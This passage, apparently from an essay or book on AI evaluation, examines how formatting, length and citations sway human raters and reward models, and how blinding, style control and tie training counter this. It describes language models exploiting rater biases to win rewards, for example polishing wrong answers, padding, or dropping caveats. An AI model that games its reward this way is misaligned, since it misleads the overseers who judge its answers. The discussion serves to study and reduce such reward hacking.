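A program can strip markup the same way every time, but rewriting requires a language model, which may drop a caveat, as in the table, or repair a contradiction that the rater should have seen. The rater then judges a text the original model did not write. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and rewriting changes the meaning of 2 percent of all answers, 20 answers are altered, which is a lot when raters are looking for 50 errors.

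In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a mild form of rewriting on a site where researchers compare models' answers to scientific questions. They told the models to write plain text without bold type or bullet points, then had another model make the format consistent, but they left the citations visible.

Automatic checkers sometimes need blinding too. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint made models answer wrongly. In one run, the grading program accepted 154 of 400 answers given without the hint and none of the 400 given with it. Every rejected answer was correct but ended with a citation marker, which the prompt had asked for and the program treated as part of the answer. When the researchers deleted the marker, all 800 answers passed, so the hint had changed only how often the model added the marker.

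### Citations that few people check

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public, who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers with clickable citations. The researchers fitted a model much like the reward-model formula, with extra terms for features such as length and number of citations. A positive coefficient for a feature means answers with more of it tended to win.

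For about 800 conversations, a language model also read the cited pages and labeled whether each one supported its claim. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a one-standard-deviation lead in supporting citations raises the predicted chance of winning from 50 to 57.2 percent (a coefficient of 0.29), and the same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7 percent (0.27). Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

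These are correlations. A model that searches more thoroughly may write better answers and also cite more loosely related pages. Miroyan and colleagues did randomize whether citations appeared in a standard format or in each company's own style, and this had no significant effect on the votes. Standardizing how citations look therefore seems unlikely to achieve much if their number still varies.

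Experiments that randomly assign citations are better evidence of cause and effect. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each person saw answers with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either web pages that matched the answer or random pages from other participants' questions.

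Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. People checked citations, by hovering over them to see the web address, in only about 10 percent of the answers that had any, and they trusted those answers less. Average trust was 7.55 when people checked random citations and 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could be due to chance. Checking may have removed the unearned trust, but people chose which answers to check and may have picked ones they already doubted.

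*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 4,927 US adults rated AI-written search answers on topics such as vaccines and inflation. Invalid reference links raised trust as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' random citations may have been easier to spot because they came from unrelated questions.

These two experiments measured trust. A person who trusts an answer more may still reject it after noticing a false claim, so neither experiment shows how many errors citations cause people to miss.

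### Why experts may respond differently

The researchers who voted in SciArena were much less impressed by irrelevant citations. The first 102 of them had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. The coefficients compare as follows:

| Feature of the answer | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
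| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting ones) |
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes. An extra standard deviation of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while an extra standard deviation of source diversity raised it by 1.8 points.

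The small positive coefficient from Zhao and colleagues does not necessarily conflict with this. Hou and colleagues held the diversity of sources constant, so their count partly measures how often an answer repeats citations to the same papers. Researchers may like a wide range of sources but dislike repetition. A second dataset showed the same pattern, but it has only 169 comparisons, made by people who had doctorates or were working toward them.

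Search Arena users could also click on citations, so access to sources cannot by itself explain why the two sites differ. Experts may have used that access more, or recognized irrelevant papers without opening them. The task also differed. Both models in a SciArena comparison worked from the same 30 retrieved passages, so extra citations did not mean extra research. Search Arena's models did their own searching, so a long list of sources could be a sign that a model had searched well. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same answers to experts and to members of the public, with working links for only half of each group.

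Hou and colleagues also tested four model judges that had no access to the sources. In each pair of answers, the researchers damaged only the reference list of one answer. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 6 to 20 points. Swapping the web addresses between references, which would send a reader to the wrong papers, lowered it by only 2 to 4 points. The judges were reacting to how the references looked, so a developer who uses such a judge has good reason to hide the reference list or give the judge a way to open the cited sources.

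### Whether blinding catches more errors

Researchers could test blinding directly by giving raters the same wrong answers with and without a cue and counting the errors they catch. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* ran nearly this test on model judges, using planted errors. On its hard items, padding misled Llama-3.3-70B far more often than polish did, so trimming the padding would have helped that judge much more than removing the polish.

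For human raters, the closest evidence concerns different layouts of a model's reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had 50 people look for errors in solutions written in six formats, including a simple chain of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller ones. The researchers used only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats, and planted a single error in some of the solutions.

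Participants preferred the plans and the smaller problems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in the simple chains. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct reasoning, and to high trust with little willingness to check. This supports presenting every answer in a simple format, but the formats differed in content as well as layout, since a plan adds text that can itself distract or mislead.

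Formatting can also help raters find errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, it seemed to help business users notice that a price comparison was missing from an AI's explanation. Eight of nine spotted the flaw when shown the formatted explanation alone, but only four of nine did when alternative methods were included. The extra material may have distracted users from a simple omission, though with groups this small, chance could account for much of the difference. Removing the formatting from a list of steps could therefore make errors harder to find, while removing distracting material could make them easier to find.

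Medicine provides a cleaner test of blinding because some trials have had both blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same outcome. *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) pooled 21 such trials. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect on the odds of a bad outcome by 36 percent. If blinded assessors found that a treatment had no effect, unblinded assessors would have found that it cut those odds by about a third. Misjudging only a few patients was enough to cause this bias.

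*Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared trials that used blinding with trials that did not, and found no average difference in estimated treatment effects. These trials also differ in many other ways, so comparisons within a trial seem more informative about how blinding affects assessors.

The medical evidence supports hiding irrelevant information from people who make subjective judgments, but it applies only partly to rating AI answers. An assessor can judge whether a patient can walk without knowing which treatment the patient received, but a rater may well need a citation to judge whether a claim is true. Medical assessors may also hope that a treatment works, while a paid rater usually has no stake in which answer wins.

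### Adjusting for style after the votes

A developer can leave the cues visible and correct for them statistically, which is known as *style control*. The ratings model includes the strength of each language model, β, and the difference in each style feature, Δ*f*:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta f\Bigr)$$

σ is the function from the reward-model formula that turns a score gap into a probability. Each γ estimates how strongly a feature such as bold type is associated with winning. Ranking the models by β alone compares them with that association removed.

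Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this kind of adjustment to about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. After they adjusted for the other formatting features, an extra standard deviation of bold type was associated with 19 percent higher odds of winning. When they also adjusted for length and language, the increase fell to 11 percent, which would raise a 50 percent chance of winning to about 53 percent. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

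The same votes can be explained by formatting or by answer quality. Suppose model X beats model Y in 60 percent of comparisons where X uses bold type and 50 percent where it does not. Style control attributes the difference to the bold type and ranks the models equally. That is right if X uses bold at random, but if X mainly uses bold when it has a complete, well-organized answer, the adjustment removes a real advantage.

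In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings before the adjustment for formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This could mean that voters overrate formatting or that better models format more. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, which do not depend on votes. The adjustment slightly lowered the agreement with all seven, though each change could be due to chance.

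Some of the new positions look plausible. On the live site in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first. But the study's main benchmark comparison didn't include that model, so judging its new position plausible depends on an expectation of where it belongs. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings both with and without style control, and running experiments that vary the formatting of identical content.

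Style control is also a poor remedy for missed errors, because it applies the average effect of style to every answer. Suppose a quarter of both plain and polished answers are wrong. Rater A accepts 90 percent of correct answers in either style, but 20 percent of wrong plain answers and 60 percent of wrong polished ones. Polish raises A's overall acceptance rate by only 10 points, because it makes no difference to correct answers. If an accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a rejected one earns 0, and the developer subtracts 0.1 for polish, wrong polished answers still earn 0.5 on average, compared with 0.2 for wrong plain ones. The correction also lowers the average reward for correct polished answers from 0.9 to 0.8, even though A did not favor them for their polish.

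### Blinding the reward model as well

Hiding a cue from raters does not hide it from a reward model that trains on the original text. Suppose blinded raters judge every answer correctly, and headings appear in 70 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of wrong ones. When a correct answer is paired with a wrong one and only one of them has headings, the answer with headings wins 78 percent of the time. The reward model can learn that headings predict winning, even though the raters never saw them. It may then rely on headings where correctness is hard to judge.

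The simplest fix is to give the reward model the same stripped text as the raters, both during training and when it scores new answers. Adding headings then does not increase the final model's reward. This works for markup, but a reward model that never sees citations cannot reward accurate ones.

Another approach is to teach the model that the cue is worthless. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, build on earlier work that added *ties* to the training data. A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ only in a cue, such as the same text with and without emojis. Each version counts as the winner half the time. If *m* is the gap between the two scores, the average penalty is

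$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\ln\sigma(m) + \ln\sigma(-m)\bigr]$$

The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the two versions score the same. If the model scores the version with emojis 2 points higher, the penalty rises to 1.13, and training narrows the gap. Collecting more ordinary comparisons does not narrow it, because they contain the same misleading correlation.

Training on a tie has little effect if the model already scores both versions alike. Moya and colleagues therefore choose the ties with the largest score gaps, which a developer can find by scoring each pair. They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to choose the better of two hotels, and irrelevant details such as the building's age were correlated with better hotels during training. In the other, the safer of two responses usually had more emojis. The test questions reversed these correlations,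 and no human raters took part.

| Ties added to training | Correct, hotels | Correct, emojis |
|---|---|---|
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 59.3% |
| 500 with the largest gaps | 92.1% | 68.4% |

Moya and colleagues trained the model directly on preferences, without a reward model, but the same penalty applies to reward models. In rater A's case, training a reward model on ties between polished and plain answers would make it score polished and plain errors alike, perhaps at 40 percent, the average of their pass rates. That would remove the reward for polishing an error, but raters would miss as many errors as before, and the reward model would score errors about as highly as one trained on rater B's verdicts.

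The method also requires changing the cue without changing the answer's quality. This is easy for emojis but harder for length, because a shorter answer may leave out something useful. It may be impossible for citations, because an answer without its sources is worse for anyone who wants to check it. Labeling the two versions as equal would teach the model that sources do not matter.

### Citations as a means of checking

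Hiding citations can make errors harder to detect. The rater who has three minutes and opens two of the drug answer's fourteen sources has a one in seven chance of finding the misreported study. Hiding the citations reduces that chance to zero, no matter how many the answer had.

Masking also hides useful warning signs. In the smaller dataset that Hou and colleagues studied, an extra standard deviation of mismatches between an answer's in-text citations and its reference list went with a 10-point lower chance of winning. Such mismatches can come from invented references, so raters had a good reason to penalize them. The four model judges showed no comparable tendency to penalize mismatches.

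Splitting the work between two raters avoids most of this problem. One rater judges whether the answer is clear, complete and plausible without seeing any citations. The other receives the claims in random order, each with its source, and decides whether the source supports the claim. The second rater doesn't see the answer's headings, length or confident opening, and so has little besides the claim and the source to judge by.

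Checking the sources takes much longer. At two sources every three minutes, checking all fourteen takes 21 minutes. Checking five at random takes seven and a half minutes and has a 36 percent chance of including the misreported study. Hou and colleagues suggest tools that show raters the key passages of cited papers, which would make each check faster, but a tool that picks the wrong passage could hide the error.

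The second person can confirm that a source supports a claim, but not that the answer cites the right sources. If the model left out a large trial that found a danger, the second person could make all fourteen comparisons and find no errors. The first rater might notice the omission, but only if they know something about the subject. For answers that depend on their sources, I would hide the citations only from people who have no time to open them.

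### Cues that remain visible

A model that is no longer rewarded for bold type may use wording to the same effect, and stripping markup doesn't remove wording. For example, it could write "the most important point is" instead of using bold, or replace a bulleted list with "first", "next" and "finally".

Hiding formatting clearly leaves some cues in place. Longer answers still tended to win in SciArena after the researchers had standardized the formatting. In the French votes, a more varied vocabulary was associated with 17 percent higher odds of winning after adjustment for formatting and length. Rough estimates from Hosking and colleagues' tone experiment suggest that a confident tone could matter more than length or vocabulary.

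Rewriting every answer in one style standardizes tone, vocabulary and layout at once, so it leaves fewer cues to exploit than hiding them one at a time. It cannot remove cues that are part of the content, such as the specific detail that the model judges in *Tampered ML* favored, without also removing the claims that the rater is supposed to check.

A fixed length limit has a similar weakness. It keeps a model from winning by padding its answers, much as word limits restrained the critics in the previous section, but it also rewards the model for leaving out whatever raters won't notice is missing. To shorten the drug answer, the model first cut the doubt about the second trial.

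A developer can check for leftover cues by running the classifier test described earlier on the blinded text. If the classifier predicts missed errors no better than chance, the blinding has probably removed the cues the classifier can detect. The developer would have to repeat the test during training, as the model's style changes. None of the experiments described here trained a model on blinded ratings, so they don't show how quickly a model would find the remaining cues.

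### Preparation costs and the user's view

Having people check sources would cost far more than preparing the text. Stripping markup costs almost nothing, and rewriting 33,000 answers would cost about 330 dollars if each rewrite costs about one cent, like a model judge's comparison. Rating those answers at three minutes each would take 1,650 hours. Checking fourteen sources in each answer, at 21 minutes per answer, would add 11,550 hours, or about a year's work for six people.

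Blinded raters also judge a version of the answer that no user will see. If raters and the reward model read only stripped text, nothing in training discourages a model from putting half its answer in bold or burying a warning in a long paragraph. Good formatting also depends on the task. In the French votes, code blocks were associated with higher odds of winning for programming questions and lower odds for writing tasks.

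Raters could judge correctness from the blinded version and presentation from the original. If the developer simply added the two scores, good presentation could offset an error. The developer could instead count presentation only for answers that pass the blinded check. A wrong answer that fails the check would then earn nothing for its formatting, but one that passes would still earn the extra reward, so the scheme depends on how well the blinded check detects errors.
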